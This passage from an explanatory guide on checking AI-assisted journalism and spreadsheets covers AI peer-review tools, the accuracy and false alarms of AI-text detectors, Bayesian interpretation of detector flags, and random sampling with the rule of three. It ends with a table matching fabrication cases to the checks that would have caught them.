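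Some tools review a whole document for mistakes instead of checking one claim at a time. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. AI reviewers may therefore have trouble noticing the kind of missing row that Excel's COPILOT function produced. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when pooling results from several systems. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did count them for a single checker. About 83% of the mistakes the checker reported in published AI papers were real, but it found only 60% of planted mistakes.

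A claim checker will also pass planted content, such as a fraudster's phone number, if the linked page contains it.

### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Someone can invent an interview by hand, and an honest reporter can use a model to tidy up accurate sentences. Two detectors rated Margaux Blanchard's Wired story, which included a made-up wedding officiant, as probably human-written.

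Detectors are more relevant when a publication restricts the use of AI itself. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI journalism mistakes* that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had broken its policy by using ChatGPT while editing them. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it.

The best detectors are now very accurate on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 texts by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Gemini flagged one. One author works for Pangram's maker. For documents averaging about 750 words, Pangram cost $376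 per 1,000, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well for $27.

False alarms may be more common on new material. The general-purpose models flagged 0.5% to 5% of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Nobody could confirm who wrote those articles, so some may have been AI-written.

Text written partly by AI is harder to classify. Detectors often label it "mixed", and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false alarms from the detector GPTZero rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed labels and low-confidence results as AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), texts with a larger share of long words tended to get higher scores from both GPTZero and another detector, Pangram, though the link was modest. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread,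 uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), though both products have changed since then.

How much a flag means also depends on how rare fakes are. Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Let b be the share of pitches that are fake, s the share of fakes that the detector flags, and f the share of honest pitches that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flagged pitches that are fake = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

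Suppose an editor receives 1,000 pitches. Suppose also that AI wrote all the fakes entirely, humans wrote all the honest pitches, and the detector catches 97% of the fakes.

| Fakes among 1,000 pitches | Fakes flagged | Honest pitches flagged if f is 1% | Flags that are right | Honest pitches flagged if f is 5% | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 194 | 8 | 96% | 40 | 83% |
| 50 | About 49 | About 10 | 84% | About 48 | 51% |
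| 10 | About 10 | About 10 | 49% | About 50 | 16% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but with a false alarm rate (f) of 1%, a flag is strong evidence when a fifth of the pitches are fake and right only about half the time when 1% are. If the false alarm rate were as low as 1 in 10,000, about 99% of the flags would be right even with only ten fakes. To interpret a flag, an editor needs to know both the false alarm rate and the share of pitches that are fake, and probably knows neither. It therefore makes more sense to ask flagged writers for their interview notes than to reject them. This is also fairer to honest writers who used AI to improve their English, because a detector might flag them correctly even though their reporting is real.

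### Spot checks

When there is too much material to check, an organisation can check a random sample. Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter is a good example, because 15 of its 53 posts contained quotes that a reporter couldn't verify. Suppose an editor had picked five posts at random and checked every quote in them. The chance of picking only good posts is:

38/53 × 37/52 × 36/51 × 35/50 × 34/49 = 0.175

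So the editor would have found at least one bad post with a probability of 1 − 0.175, or 82.5%. The general formula for N items, of which K are bad and n are in the sample, is:

probability of finding at least one = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) means the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten posts in the sample, the probability rises to 97.6%.

This assumes that the editor recognises every bad post. If the editor recognises only three out of four, the chance of finding a bad post in a sample of five drops to about 71%. Rare errors are much harder to find. If only one of the 53 posts had been bad, a sample of five would have included it 9% of the time.

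If n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. After 60 checks with no errors, the rate is below about 5%, and after 300 it is below about 1%. The rule works because, if each item has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that n random items are all correct is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The approximation works well for samples of about 30 or more.

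The rule of three also applies to tests of AI detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of zero for Pangram and GPTZero, based on 200 human texts. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 15 false accusations per 1,000 honest pitches. Pangram's test on 9,687 texts, which also produced no false alarms, puts its rate below about 0.03%, but only for similar texts.

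Checking a sample is a good way to expose an unreliable process, because one invented quote is enough to show that the writer's method lets them through. It then makes sense to check everything. But finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the remaining items are correct. If 300 random cells in a sheet of 3,000 are correct, about 27 of the other 2,700 could still be wrong, possibly including the figure that goes to the board. It is therefore best to check the most important items individually and sample the rest.

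Checking 60 spreadsheet cells that all depend on the same formula provides much less evidence than checking 60 independent cells, so a reviewer would learn more by sampling different formulas.

### Which check would have caught each case

Matching known errors to checks makes checking look easier than it was. Someone reading about the Ars Technica story now knows which quotes to look up, but the reporter had no reason to suspect those quotes and would have had to check every quote in every story. People in most experiments also know they are supposed to find mistakes, whereas a traveller searching for a shuttle to their ship is not looking for any. Some checks would still have been easy at the time, such as sorting the column of contract values.

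| Case | Cheapest check that would probably have caught it | Why it was harder at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 22,517 in ICAEW's test projection | Recalculating the row with a native formula | The figure looked right, and someone who can write the formula hardly needs the AI |
| $34 million contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs | Sorting the column of values | It was hardly any harder, with about 1,100 identical values |
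| Galena's $31 million building | Asking the Galena school district | The website itself had named the wrong state |
| Royal Caribbean helpline | Using the number on the invoice | The customer had already looked in the app and was about to travel |
| Swiss airline helpline | Comparing the number with the airline's own website | The number on the tickets was dead and the website's chat queue wasn't moving |
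| Swiggy helpline | Using the help chat in the app | Customers can't easily discover that a company has no helpline |
| Ars Technica's quotes | Searching the blog post for the words | The reporter thought his notes contained exact quotes |
| Vandermeersch's newsletter | Searching a cited report for one of its quotes | Few people would think of auditing a former editor-in-chief |
| The New York Times' Poilievre quote | Searching the captions of the linked speech, or watching it | The link made the quote look well sourced, and a video takes longer to check |
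| Berlingske's experts | Looking for their names in the paper's earlier article | The tool returned quotes as if it had received that article |
| *The Future of Truth* | Searching the source of each quote after the last AI edit | A quote could pass an early check and change later |
| Summer reading list | Looking up the titles in a library catalogue | The authors were real, and the list arrived as finished content from a supplier |
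| Margaux Blanchard at Wired | Asking for full payment details before commissioning | Freelancers usually invoice last |
| Victoria Goldiee's articles | Emailing one of the people quoted | The quotes sounded like those people, and a reply can take days |
| Caroline Williams's impostor at Science | Writing to the address on the real journalist's website | Her genuine career seemed to answer any doubts |
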